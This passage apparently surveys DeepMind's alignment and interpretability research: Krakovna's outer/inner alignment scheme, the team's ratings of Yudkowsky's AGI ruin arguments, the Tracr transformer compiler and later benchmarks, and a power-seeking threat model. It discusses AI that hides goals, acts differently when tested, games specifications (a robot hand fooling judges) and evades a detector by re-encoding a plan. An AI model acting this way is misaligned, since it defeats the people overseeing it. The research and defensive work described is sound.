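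The scheme builds on DeepMind's 2018 division of AI safety and separates three descriptions of what a system should do or is doing. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is what they build into the training, such as a reward function. The revealed specification is the objective an observer would infer from the system's behaviour. A system is aligned when its revealed specification matches the ideal one. The match can fail between the ideal and design specifications, or between the design and revealed specifications.

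Outer alignment means that the design specification matches the ideal one. Krakovna gives the example of a simulated robot hand that people trained by judging videos of its attempts to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it seemed to grasp it. The training rewarded attempts that looked right to the judges, who wanted the hand to actually grasp the ball.

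Inner alignment means that the revealed specification matches the design specification. In the game CoinRun, an agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When experimenters put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles but ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned the wrong goal even though the feedback it got in training was correct. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. One of the agents in DeepMind's grass-and-sand maze had the same problem in 2021.

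Krakovna divides alignment work into components, which are outer and inner alignment, and enablers, which make it easier to get the components right but do not align a system by themselves. Mechanistic interpretability is an enabler. The others are research on bad incentives, such as an incentive to gain power or avoid being switched off, and work on foundations, such as what it means for a system to have a goal.

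Krakovna expected interpretability to help explain why a system behaves as it does and perhaps to detect unwanted goals. Future tools might also help check whether other alignment techniques had avoided bad incentives. When she discussed inner alignment, she included models that pursue an undesired goal and hide it from their designers, and she listed interpretability as one possible way to detect them. The 2019 *Safe Machine Learning* workshop had not mentioned such models, but by 2022 detecting them had become part of the case for interpretability.

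Krakovna's optimism came partly from research outside DeepMind. Researchers had found circuits in image classifiers, including a car detector that combined windows at the top of the picture with wheels at the bottom. They had then found meaningful circuits in transformers, which have a very different design. She thought this made it more likely that interpretability would work on advanced systems with yet another design.

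She also cited experiments in which researchers changed a small set of a GPT model's weights so that it gave a false answer to a factual question, and the change carried over to other contexts. She saw this as evidence that language models store knowledge locally, which would make them easier to interpret. But the experiments show only that changing those weights changes the model's answers. The new answer might override a fact that other parts of the network also store.

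Finding a goal in a model is probably harder than finding a fact, because a researcher who edits a fact knows what to look for and can ask the model about it afterwards. In learned optimization, a trained network runs its own search for ways to achieve an objective. Krakovna described this as still hypothetical in AI systems, so researchers who wanted to detect dangerous objectives in such a network had no accepted example on which to test a detector.

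### The team's answers to arguments for AGI ruin

In June 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a list of 43 arguments for expecting AGI to end in disaster. Arguments 25 to 33 appear under the heading of transparency and interpretability. Eight members of the Alignment team rated the arguments and commented on many of them. Krakovna published their anonymous answers on 12 August in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), noting that the answers did not represent the views of DeepMind or its other safety researchers.

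The table counts the written comments on each of the nine claims. Not all eight people explained their ratings, so the table doesn't include every vote. "Agree" includes "mostly agree".

| Claim | Agree | Unclear or not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25. Nobody knows what is going on inside large networks | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 26. Learning that a system plans to kill people does not enable anyone to build a stronger one that doesn't | 4 | 0 | 0 |
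| 27. Training against what a tool detects also selects for thoughts it cannot detect | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 28. A powerful AI considers options that people cannot foresee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 29. People cannot judge the real consequences of an AI's outputs from the outputs alone | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 30. No output that people can check is powerful enough to save the world | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 31. Behaviour cannot reliably reveal what an AI wants to hide | 3 | 1 | 0 |
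| 32. Imitating human text is powerful enough only if it creates an inner intelligence that does not imitate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 33. An AI's way of thinking is utterly alien | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Krakovna's summary of the full ratings shows how incomplete the comments are. Nobody commented on the claim about unforeseen options, but the summary lists it among those with the most agreement. It lists the claim about checkable outputs as one of the most controversial, along with those about imitation and alien thinking. Both people who commented on the checkable outputs claim disagreed with it, so some of the others must have been more sympathetic.

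The comments on hidden deception give the clearest reason for moving from behavioural experiments to studying a network's internals. The agents in DeepMind's 2021 mazes could not tell that they were being tested, so an experimenter could learn their rule by moving the pill. A system that recognizes the experiment could go to the pill in every test maze and do something else after release. Three respondents accepted that behaviour is unreliable evidence about such a system, though one accepted this only for highly intelligent AI. A fourth thought it depended on how well the system understood its own situation. One of the three pointed out that interpretability tools would let researchers look beyond behaviour. Another noted that there was still no good way to check an AI's goals, which is where deception would matter most.

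Nobody claimed the tools were nearly ready. One respondent thought that interpretability had made more progress than they expected in 2017, but that it was still far from explaining most of what happens in a large network. Another expected understanding to improve and was mainly unsure whether it would improve in time.

Respondents also differed about claim 17 on Yudkowsky's list, that nobody knows how to give a system particular inner properties or verify that it has them. In three comments, respondents mostly or fully agreed. Two respondents mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability could address the problem.

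The most important disagreement with Yudkowsky was about what people would do with an interpretability tool that worked. In all four comments on number 26, the respondents mostly agreed that detecting a murderous plan would not by itself produce a safe system, but none concluded that detection was of little use. One wrote that conclusive evidence of such a plan in an existing prototype would dramatically change the conversation among AI laboratories and in the wider world. A team that could advise a project but not stop it could plausibly lower risk by producing such evidence.

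Another respondent hoped to use interpretability during training, so that no system with such a plan would arise. Yudkowsky's number 27 is an objection to this. Suppose a detector computes a warning w · z from a network's activations z, and training penalizes high warnings. Training can lower the penalty by removing the deceptive plan, or by changing the network to represent the plan in a direction v for which w · v = 0. In the second case, the warning stays at zero while the plan remains. One respondent expected interpretability to help train a safe system if number 27 turned out to be false.

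The respondents did not settle whether training a model against a detector would remove the problem it detects or hide it, as Yudkowsky argued. One called his argument an important point to be careful about, and another did not know how much it would matter in practice. A third thought he had written as if training would certainly hide the problem, when nobody knew which would happen. That seems the right criticism of the argument as stated, but it does not help a laboratory decide whether to train against its only detector. The laboratory could use the detector only for testing, but would then lose the benefit that one respondent hoped to get from training against it.

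One respondent accepted that nobody can fully evaluate the consequences of an AI's advice, but suggested evaluating the reasoning behind it. Another rejected the claim about checkable outputs because verifying an answer is easier than finding one. For example, a chess player may understand a winning combination that they would never have found. The argument is weaker when the advice depends on long-term judgement, as the grandmasters' mixed results with AlphaZero's moves later showed.

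The AlphaZero study offered some evidence against the claim that an AI's thinking is utterly alien, but none of the four comments on this claim mentions the study. The one respondent who disagreed with the claim cited the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds will arrive at similar concepts because of how the world is structured. If the hypothesis is correct, networks should be easier to interpret.

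The ratings call for some caution because, Krakovna reports, people often agreed with an argument as stated but not with its implications for risk. She says separate scores for the two would have been better. In the comments on number 26, for example, four people who mostly agreed with a pessimistic claim used it to explain why interpretability would be valuable.

Krakovna ended her post's summary with a list of possible consequences for the team's work. For example, the team might "continue and expand" its research on mechanistic interpretability and process-based feedback, and run experiments on how often training selects for undetectable thoughts as systems become more capable. She later wrote in a review of the survey that the team was working on basically everything on the list.

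### Who started the interpretability work

Tom McGrath, who worked at DeepMind from 2019 to 2023, told the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he joined the company's safety team after a PhD in applied mathematics and statistics and "fell in love with doing interpretability research" there. In the same interview, he said that one of the great questions about interpretability is what it is good for, and that he had co-founded the company Goodfire to find out. The Alignment team's rule was that researchers should answer that question before they began, but McGrath's enthusiasm for the research seems not to have depended on having an answer.

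McGrath wanted people concerned about AI risk to examine the AlphaZero study. In forum comments, he wrote that he had been trying to prepare a summary of a paper for LessWrong, whose readers he expected to provide the strongest counterarguments. He doesn't name the paper, but he mentions factors that the team had published online and the paper's discussion of the problems with probes, which both fit the chess study. He called the work "meta-interpretability" because it examined whether interpretability was possible in principle and did little interpretability itself.

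Shah seems to have seen the chess study as separate too. In a forum discussion after the survey, he listed what the two safety teams had worked on since he joined in late 2020, and described their mechanistic interpretability research as unpublished so far. The AlphaZero paper had been public since November 2021, so he evidently did not count it. He cautioned that his list described what particular people did, and that the teams had no single agenda.

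Accounts differ on who led mechanistic interpretability at DeepMind. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, writes that McGrath founded the mechanistic interpretability team, but gives no date. Deng worked for Goodfire, which had an interest in presenting McGrath, its chief scientist, well to investors and customers. *Thomas McGrath*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, puts interpretability of language models and AlphaZero at the top of his work at DeepMind but does not mention founding a team. Krakovna and Shah, in slides from March 2023, name Vladimir Mikulik as the leader of the Alignment team's mechanistic interpretability work.

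These accounts may all be right, since McGrath could have started a group that Mikulik later led. An informal group can also become a team gradually, without a clear founding date. The project was under way by 13 May 2022, when Shah and Irving listed it among the team's current work. When Nanda appeared on AXRP in February 2023, he was about to join what the podcast called DeepMind's language model interpretability team. According to Robert Wiblin, who later interviewed him, Nanda expected to work there without managing anyone, but took over when the team's leader stepped down.

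## Tracr: building transformers whose workings are known

Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in January 2023, makes transformers without training them. It converts a short, human-readable program into the parameters of a transformer that carries out the same steps. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks with known workings because researchers had no reliable way to tell whether an explanation of a trained network was right. Vladimir Mikulik of the Alignment team proposed the idea for Tracr.

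### The missing answer key

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer to sort numbers, and an interpretability tool indicates that one attention head compares the numbers and another moves each number to its place. That explanation may be right, or the network may use a different method in which those two heads play only a small part. The researcher can ablate the heads, but the results need interpreting too, and nobody has a description of the network's true method to compare with the tool's explanation.

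Some researchers had dealt with this by planting a known pattern in the training data. For example, if most photographs of one class have the same background, an image classifier can learn to recognize the class by its background, and a good interpretability tool should detect this if it happens. But the planted pattern is only part of what the network learns. Others relied on circuits already worked out by hand in trained networks. This takes a lot of labour, and the result can still be wrong or incomplete. Lindner and colleagues give the example of induction heads, which Anthropic researchers had proposed as an explanation of in-context learning. Later work showed that the hypothesis needed changes before it could adequately explain even small transformers without MLP layers.

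The Tracr paper compared interpretability research to inventing a microscope lens without ever looking at a familiar shape. A compiled transformer, whose workings are known, would serve as that shape.

### RASP, a language for transformers

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, which Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021 as a readable way to describe what transformers compute. RASP has two types of variable, sequence operations and selectors. A sequence operation, or s-op, takes the input sequence and returns one value for each position. The two built-in s-ops are `tokens`, which returns the input itself, and `indices`, which returns the position numbers (0, 1, 2, 3 for the input x, a, c, x). A selector is a grid of true-or-false entries, one for each pair of positions, that records which positions each position should take information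 from.

Programs change these variables with two types of instruction. An elementwise instruction computes something at each position separately, such as whether the token there is "x". A select-aggregate instruction builds a selector by comparing two s-ops, then combines the values at the selected positions, usually by averaging them.

This division closely follows the design of a transformer. MLP layers can carry out elementwise instructions, and attention heads can carry out select-aggregate instructions. The selector determines the head's matrix W_QK, and the aggregation determines W_OV.

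Lindner and colleagues use a program called `frac_prevs` as their main example. It calculates, for each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. The second selects, for each position, that position and all the earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. On the input x, a, c, x, the program gives these values:

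| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens selected by `prevs` | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Despite the program's name, the count includes the current token, which is why the first value is 1.

### From program to parameters

Tracr turns a RASP program into a transformer in six steps:

1. It draws the program as a graph, with a node for every operation and arrows showing which operations need the results of others. In `frac_prevs`, the tokens lead to `is_x`, and `is_x` and the indices both lead to the final result.
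2. It works out which values each s-op could take. This is possible because the vocabulary and the length of the input are limited. With the tokens "x" and "y" and at most three positions, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1. Tracr uses simple rules for this step and sometimes lists values that never occur.
3. It translates each node separately, turning elementwise operations into MLP blocks and select-aggregate operations into attention blocks. An MLP block for categories works as a lookup table. One for numbers approximates the required function with straight segments.
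4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. The result is correct but may have more layers than necessary.
5. It joins the blocks into a complete model and gives every s-op its own dimensions of the residual stream, the running vector that all the layers share. No other s-op ever uses those dimensions.
6. It writes out the matrices of numbers that an ordinary transformer needs.

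Tracr uses an intermediate language called craft between RASP and the final matrices. Every dimension in craft has a readable label, and researchers later use these labels as the answer key. The finished network is a standard decoder-only transformer, the general design used in GPT models, but without layer normalization, an operation that rescales the vectors between layers.

### Following the example through the layers

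The compiled `frac_prevs` model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, including dimensions for the different tokens and positions and a constant called `one`, equal to 1. The other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model receives a special token marking the beginning of the sequence before the example's four tokens, so the residual stream for this input is a table of 5 × 14 = 70 numbers.

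At the position of "a", the vector starts with a 1 in the dimension `tokens:a`, a 1 in `indices:1` and a 1 in `one`. Its entries for `is_x` and `frac_prevs` are both 0. The model has four layers:

- The first attention layer does nothing. It exists only because the design always starts with attention.
- The first MLP layer fills in `is_x`. It writes a 1 at both positions with an "x", so the vector for "a" does not change.
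- The second attention layer computes the averages and writes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2 into `frac_prevs`. The vector for "a" now has 0.5 there.
- The second MLP layer does nothing, because every attention layer must have an MLP layer after it.

The output stage then reads the answer from the `frac_prevs` dimension. These values match those in Lindner and colleagues' step-by-step account of the model.

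Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the second attention layer can only approximate an average over the selected positions. Tracr gives each selected position a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0, then multiplies the scores by 100. For the token "c", the scores are 100, 100, 100 and 0. After softmax, the first three positions each have a weight of almost exactly 1/3, and the last has about e⁻¹⁰⁰ times that weight. The head's output is approximately 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3.

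Softmax weights must also sum to 1, so an attention head always has to attend to something, even though a RASP selector can select no positions. Tracr solves this with a token at the beginning of the sequence. The token's score is 1/2, or 50 after scaling, so it gets almost no weight when any other position is selected and nearly all the weight when none is. Lindner and colleagues added the token for practical reasons, but they mention that trained transformers sometimes show similar behaviour.

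### Sorting, brackets and a reader's correction

A second program sorts numbers that are all different. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller, and this count is the number's position in the sorted sequence, starting from 0. In the sequence 5, 2, 9, the counts are 1, 0 and 2, so the sorted sequence is 2, 5, 9.

Attention computes averages, so the compiled model has to derive the counts from them. For each number, one head attends equally to the w smaller numbers and to the beginning-of-sequence token. That token contributes a 1 and the others contribute 0, so the head's output is x = 1/(1 + w). The next MLP layer recovers the count as w = 1/x − 1. If three numbers are smaller, the head outputs 1/4 and the MLP layer turns this into 3. A second attention layer then moves each number to its sorted position.

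Two equal numbers would have the same count and be assigned the same position. Lindner and colleagues avoid this in an extended program that adds to each number a small multiple of its input position before comparing, so the first of two equal numbers becomes slightly smaller.

The most complex example checks whether brackets are balanced. It runs `frac_prevs` once for opening brackets and once for closing ones, and subtracts the results. The sequence fails if the difference is ever negative, because a bracket has closed before it opened, or if it doesn't end at zero. For a single pair of brackets, the compiled model that computes this difference has no more layers than `frac_prevs` alone, since it runs both calculations in parallel. DeepMind's researchers could compile programs for all the tasks in the original RASP paper, although they had to rewrite a few.

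They had to rewrite some of them because Tracr restricts how programs combine selectors. RASP lets a programmer select positions that meet two unrelated conditions at once. In the first version of the Tracr paper, Lindner and colleagues argued that a single attention head could not do this efficiently. A LessWrong reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that adding the two heads' score matrices would work. Positions that meet both conditions then score 2, and positions that meet only one score 1. If the beginning-of-sequence token scores 1.5, softmax picks the positions that score 2, or that token if there are none. Lindner and colleagues agreed in the forum discussion and credited Gurkenglas in the later version.

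The later version also includes János Kramár's proof that the same approach fails for "either condition" except in special cases. Addition again gives scores of 1 and 2, but both scores should now get equal weight. Multiplying by 100 turns them into 100 and 200, so positions that meet both conditions get nearly all the weight and those that meet only one get almost none. Tracr therefore still supports combined selectors only in simple cases.

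### Superposition

Every variable in a compiled model has its own dimensions, which makes the model easy to read but unlike a trained one. Trained networks seem to use superposition, so the directions of their features overlap.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), f₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

To read a feature, a later layer takes the dot product of the current vector with that feature's direction. If only the first feature is active, the vector is (1, 0) and the readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then gives the right answer, (1, 0, 0). But if the first two features are both active, the vector is (1/2, √3/2) and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The network still detects both features, but at half their true strength.

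Superposition therefore works best for features that are rarely active at the same time. In the example, ablating the first dimension would disturb all three features.

When DeepMind released Tracr, researchers had observed superposition only in networks that had at most two layers and carried out very simple algorithms. Lindner and colleagues saw compiled models as a way to study superposition in transformers that compute an answer in several steps.

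### Compressing a compiled model

The experiment compresses a compiled model's residual stream from D dimensions to a smaller number, d, using a single matrix W. The model applies W whenever a layer writes to the residual stream and the transpose of W whenever a layer reads from it. Training adjusts only W and leaves all the other parameters as Tracr set them. For a compression from 14 dimensions to 6, W has 14 × 6 = 84 entries.

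Training minimizes the average over many inputs of

loss = L_out + Σᵢ |hᵢ − ĥᵢ|²

L_out measures how far the compressed model's output is from the original's. In the second term, hᵢ is the output of layer i in the original model and ĥᵢ is the corresponding output in the compressed one. This term is meant to preserve the original's method as well as its answer, because a model that reached the same answer differently would have different intermediate values. A run took one to four hours on two processor cores, so researchers without a laboratory's computing budget could repeat the experiment.

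The `frac_prevs` model performed essentially as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14, but worse with fewer than 6.

Some of this saving comes from dropping unneeded features rather than from superposition. Lindner and colleagues examined a version with 8 dimensions and calculated how much the directions of the original features overlapped. The model had discarded the dimensions for the tokens "a", "b" and "c", which the program doesn't need because it only checks whether a token is "x". The most important features, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, had mostly kept separate dimensions.

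The position indicators did overlap. Exactly one of them is active at each position in the text, which makes them good candidates for superposition, as in the triangle example. The result agrees with what Anthropic researchers had found in simpler networks, where unimportant features disappeared and less important ones shared dimensions.

The trained matrix W preserved the information the computation needed. Principal component analysis, the standard compression method that Mikulik and colleagues had used on their agents' memories, gave a different result because it keeps the directions in which the data vary most, whether or not the program uses them.

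Going beyond the earlier research, Lindner and colleagues found that `is_x` and `tokens:x` shared part of their space although they are often active together, which would normally cause interference. Mixing them up does little harm because they carry almost the same information. Networks that compute in several steps probably contain many such pairs, because later variables depend on earlier ones. The researchers could recognize this overlap only because they already knew what every feature meant, whereas in a trained model they would have to discover the two features first.

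### When the answer key stopped fitting

A compressed model would be a more realistic test for interpretability tools, as long as it still followed the original program. To check this, the researchers compared the layer outputs of the original and compressed models by their cosine similarity:

cos(h, ĥ) = (h · ĥ) / (|h| |ĥ|)

Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For example, (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.8.

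The compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original model's stayed at about 0.8. The difference came from the variable for each number's target position. The original model stores this as a category, with a separate dimension for each possible position, so position 2 of five, counting from zero, might be (0, 0, 1, 0, 0). The compressed model seems to store it along one dimension, as a quantity that grows with the position.

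This happened even though the training penalized differences between the layers. Lindner and colleagues call it a setback for using compression as part of the compiler, because Tracr's labels no longer described exactly how the model worked. They also see an opportunity, since such discrepancies could reveal how neural networks tend to represent a computation.

The seriousness of the setback depends on what a researcher wants to test. The compressed model may still count the smaller numbers and move each number to the resulting position. If so, it would probably be a fair test of a tool that reports which heads are involved. It would not be a fair test of a probe that looks for five separate position features, because the probe could fail simply because those features no longer exist. Researchers can't detect this problem from the accuracy score, since the original and compressed models give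 nearly the same answers. They have to compare the models' internal states.

### What a good result on a compiled model means

Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation" of a tool, because compiled models are much cleaner than trained ones. In a Tracr model, each feature lies exactly along one of the network's dimensions, so a person can often understand the computation by looking at the activations. A tool might succeed only because of this. Rotating the residual stream so that every feature spreads across many dimensions would make the test harder without changing what the network computes.

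Compiled models can also do less than trained ones. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its components often make some tokens more likely and others less likely. RASP programs have definite outputs and cannot represent these adjustments to probabilities. Their selectors either select a position or don't, while a trained head can attend strongly to one position and weakly to another. Lindner and colleagues do not expect anyone to ever compile a full language model.

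A tool that fails on compiled models can't always be ruled out, even though the phrase "minimum bar" suggests it can. Lindner and colleagues concede that some methods might rely on properties that only trained models have. A failure on a Tracr model shows that the method doesn't work on that model, but researchers need to do further work to find out whether it would also fail on a trained network.

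The Tracr paper also suggests uses that depend less on how closely compiled models resemble trained ones. A researcher who thinks they understand one component of a trained network could replace it with a compiled version and see whether the network still works. Researchers had already done something similar by hand in the network that learned modular addition. When they replaced some of its components with an idealized version of the proposed algorithm, performance sometimes improved, which is strong evidence for the proposal. People can also study compiled models to learn how a transformer might carry out an algorithm.

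### Testing automated circuit discovery

In the forum discussion of the release, Lindner and colleagues wrote that they would not prioritize developing Tracr further until people used it for research. They had deliberately left out many possible features and barely had time for the superposition experiments. The developer of TransformerLens, a software library for mechanistic interpretability, had already made a rough conversion of Tracr models to PyTorch, a popular machine learning framework, so that more people could try them.

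A research use of Tracr followed within months, in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, April 2023). The paper presented ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC treats the network as a graph of components and connections. It starts at the output and works backwards, replacing what each connection carries with the activation from a different, "corrupted" input. If this changes the network's output by less than a chosen threshold τ, the algorithm removes the connection permanently. The remaining connections are the proposed circuit.

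The researchers tested ACDC on five tasks. Three used trained language models, and their reference answers were circuits that other people had found by hand. The remaining two used Tracr models, one that calculates the proportion of "x" tokens and one that reverses a sequence. The researchers knew the complete circuit for certain only in these two tasks.

ACDC did badly on both compiled Tracr models when it used corrupted activations, but it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when it replaced activations with zeros. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer corrupted activations, because other researchers had argued that zeros push a trained network into states that never occur naturally.

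A likely reason is that some of the information in a compiled circuit is the same for every input. The position indicators for a four-token sequence do not depend on the tokens, so replacing them with the ones from another four-token sequence changes nothing. ACDC would then treat the connection as unnecessary, although the program could not work without it. Replacing the indicators with zeros, however, destroys the information. Zero also means "absent" in a compiled model, which need not be true in a trained one.

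Lindner and colleagues later wrote that the ACDC researchers had used Tracr "successfully". This is true in that the known circuits exposed a weakness that circuits found by hand might have hidden, since a person using the same patching method could miss the same connections. But anyone who used the Tracr results to choose a replacement value for language models might have chosen badly.

A later paper, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, describes a method that perfectly recovered the circuits of two Tracr models. The method also scaled to Code Llama-13B, a language model about 100 times larger than those that automated circuit discovery usually handles. The two Tracr models cannot be used to rank methods that all recover their circuits perfectly.

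### Translating networks back into programs

Tracr can also produce training data. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) trained a network to read a compiled transformer's parameters and write the RASP program behind them. They generated random programs of 5 to 12 lines and discarded those that did not compile properly or took too long, which left about 533,000 pairs of programs and transformers.

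The decompiler is itself a transformer, adapted from the design of OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper. It takes in the weight matrices, one per token, and writes the program piece by piece. Thurnherr and Riesen tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, the decompiler always saw the correct program up to the piece it had to predict. In the other, it had to continue from its own earlier output.

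| Result | Continuing the correct program | Continuing its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Program identical to the original | about 30% | 26% |
| Program compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Program gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

Without the correct program to follow, the decompiler produced fewer exact copies but many more working programs. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that this is because it could generate later lines to fit its own earlier ones. For example, if it stores an intermediate result in a different order from the original, it can keep using that order.

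The 73 per cent figure is encouraging, but it measures only whether the outputs match, and two programs can compute the same outputs differently. The 26 per cent figure is too strict because it counts harmless differences as errors. In one case, the original and decompiled programs used different functions that agree for all numbers from zero upwards, and the variable they were applied to was never negative. The share of programs that correctly describe the transformer's method probably lies between the two figures.

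*Decompiling Tracr Transformers*, an Alignment Forum post about the project, has a section on using one neural network to explain others, headed "In defence of fighting fire with fire". The explaining network may be just as hard to understand as the networks it explains. This matters less with Tracr, because anyone can compile the proposed program and compare the resulting parameters with the original ones, a check that isn't available for trained networks.

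Thurnherr and Riesen acknowledge several obstacles to using the method on trained networks. Tracr's matrices consist mostly of zeros, whereas trained matrices are dense and have no obvious structure. The decompiler was about a thousand times larger than the networks it could decompile, which would be unworkable for a large language model. Even a correct RASP program of 5 to 12 lines could take a person several minutes to understand. They suggest that future decompilers take on the more modest task of detecting particular features of a network, such as backdoors or deceptive tendencies.

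### More realistic networks with known circuits

Compression had not solved the problem of making a network resemble a trained one while keeping its circuits known. *InterpBench* (2024) addresses this problem with a collection of 86 small transformers with known circuits. The researchers started from Tracr models and trained new transformers to match their internal causes and effects as well as their outputs.

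The training relies on interchange interventions, the same idea as activation patching. In the `frac_prevs` program, the input x, a, c, x gives `is_x` the values 1, 0, 0, 1, while the input a, a, c, x gives it the values 0, 0, 0, 1. If the program runs on the first input but with the second set of values inserted, the output should be 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The new transformer has a component that is supposed to represent `is_x`. Training copies that component's activations from the run on the second input into the run on the first, and penalizes the transformer if its output is not 0, 0, 0, 1/4.

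An earlier form of this training did not produce transformers that correctly implemented the Tracr circuits. Components outside the intended circuit could still contribute to the answer, so the researchers used a stricter version, Strict Interchange Intervention Training, which also penalizes such contributions. The resulting networks have weights and activations close to those of naturally trained transformers.

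On these networks, ACDC identified the true circuits substantially better than subnetwork probing did, and was statistically indistinguishable from edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. Such a comparison is hard to make using circuits that people found by hand, because when a method disagrees with one of those circuits, the circuit may be wrong.

The networks in *InterpBench* are still very small, and each contains only one algorithm, whereas a language model uses the same components for an enormous number of tasks. *InterpBench* is therefore still a minimum test of an interpretability method. It is more convincing than Tracr alone, because a method's failure to find the circuit is harder to blame on the unnaturally tidy weights of compiled networks.

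By 2026, researchers were using these networks to test whether language models can do part of the interpretation. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits with 163 labelled components. The language model has to explain what the components do, and the original RASP program supplies the correct answer. A language model may have read about well-known circuits from trained models in published papers, so the benchmark uses a variety of compiled tasks to reduce the risk that it repeats an explanation from memory. Because the circuits have only about two labelled components each on average, a high score would not show that a language model could interpret the much larger circuits in trained networks.

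Friedman, Wettig and Chen built on RASP in *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023) to train transformers that are interpretable by design, so nobody has to write the program by hand. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a language and compiler inspired by RASP and Tracr. Its programs can contain loops, which the earlier languages do not support. Most of the ALTA team worked at Google DeepMind, so the company was still developing compiled transformers two years after Tracr.

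### Tracr and the safety teams

The Alignment team required a theory of change for every new project, but the Tracr paper does not contain one. The abstract of the first version begins with the difficulty of evaluating interpretability tools when nobody knows how the models work. Lindner and colleagues presented the later version at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. There they begin by noting that large language models are powerful but poorly understood. They describe Tracr's benefit as faster progress in interpretability, and do not mention alignment, misaligned goals or deception as reasons for the work.

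The people involved had closer ties to safety than the paper's text suggests. According to the author contributions, Mikulik proposed the idea and wrote DeepMind's implementation of RASP, and he and Tom McGrath advised on the research direction. David Lindner, who was at ETH Zurich but did the work at DeepMind, led the project and ran the compression experiments. The acknowledgments thank Victoria Krakovna of the Alignment team for collaborating on early experiments with compiling RASP, and Geoffrey Irving, who with Rohin Shah had advertised jobs in the two safety teams, for discussions. They also thank Chris Olah and Tristan Hume, who had worked on Anthropic's transformer research, for comments on a draft.

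The paper lists its authors' affiliation as DeepMind but doesn't name a team. Mikulik proposed the project and Krakovna helped to start it, however, so it very probably came out of the safety teams' interpretability work, which Shah said in 2022 had not yet been published.

If a laboratory wants to rely on a tool to find dangerous computations in a model, it needs to know how often the tool misses them. A tester could write a RASP program that behaves normally until a rare token appears, compile it with Tracr, and see whether the tool finds the exception. The examples in the paper count, sort and check brackets, and none contains a hidden behavior of this kind.

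## The plan of March 2023: interpretability as a way to detect misaligned reasoning

David Lindner, who led the Tracr project, left misaligned AI out of the paper. But two months before Tracr's release, he had co-written "Clarifying AI X-risk", an account of how misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. It was published on 1 November 2022 and had eight authors, including Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna. In March 2023, Krakovna and Shah published an outline of the Alignment team's plan, which was based on this account. Under the plan, mechanistic interpretability would be used to detect misaligned reasoning in a model even if its behaviour looked fine.

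### The threat model

Shah, in *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build AGI, and a risk model, which explains how AGI then leads to an existential catastrophe. "Clarifying AI X-risk" focuses on the risk model. The researchers reviewed published threat models and sorted them by the technical cause of the problem and the path from that cause to catastrophe. In a companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, they judged each threat model by how well it would help them think of alignment projects and choose between them.

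One technical cause is specification gaming, in which some bad training feedback leads a system to score well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. The post counts feedback as good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. The other cause is goal misgeneralization, as in the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. Either can lead to catastrophe through complicated interactions between many AI systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop, or through a single misaligned system that seeks power because more power gives it more ways to achieve its goal.

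Five of the reviewed threat models combined both causes with a power-seeking system, and DeepMind's researchers settled on the same combination. They had asked how misaligned AI would most likely cause an existential catastrophe if it did cause one, which is a separate question from how likely such a catastrophe is. *cheat sheet of ai x risk*, a LessWrong post written in response, argues that some of the reviewed threat models need finer distinctions between technical causes than their categories make.

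Krakovna presented the team's scenario at a seminar of the MATS training programme, and she and Shah posted the slides on 7 March 2023. They expected AGI to come from scaled-up foundation models, large networks trained on broad data such as internet text. Developers would then fine-tune these models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements of the outputs provide the reward. Such a system might become goal-directed. It might also become situationally aware, understanding that it runs on a computer and that people are training it.

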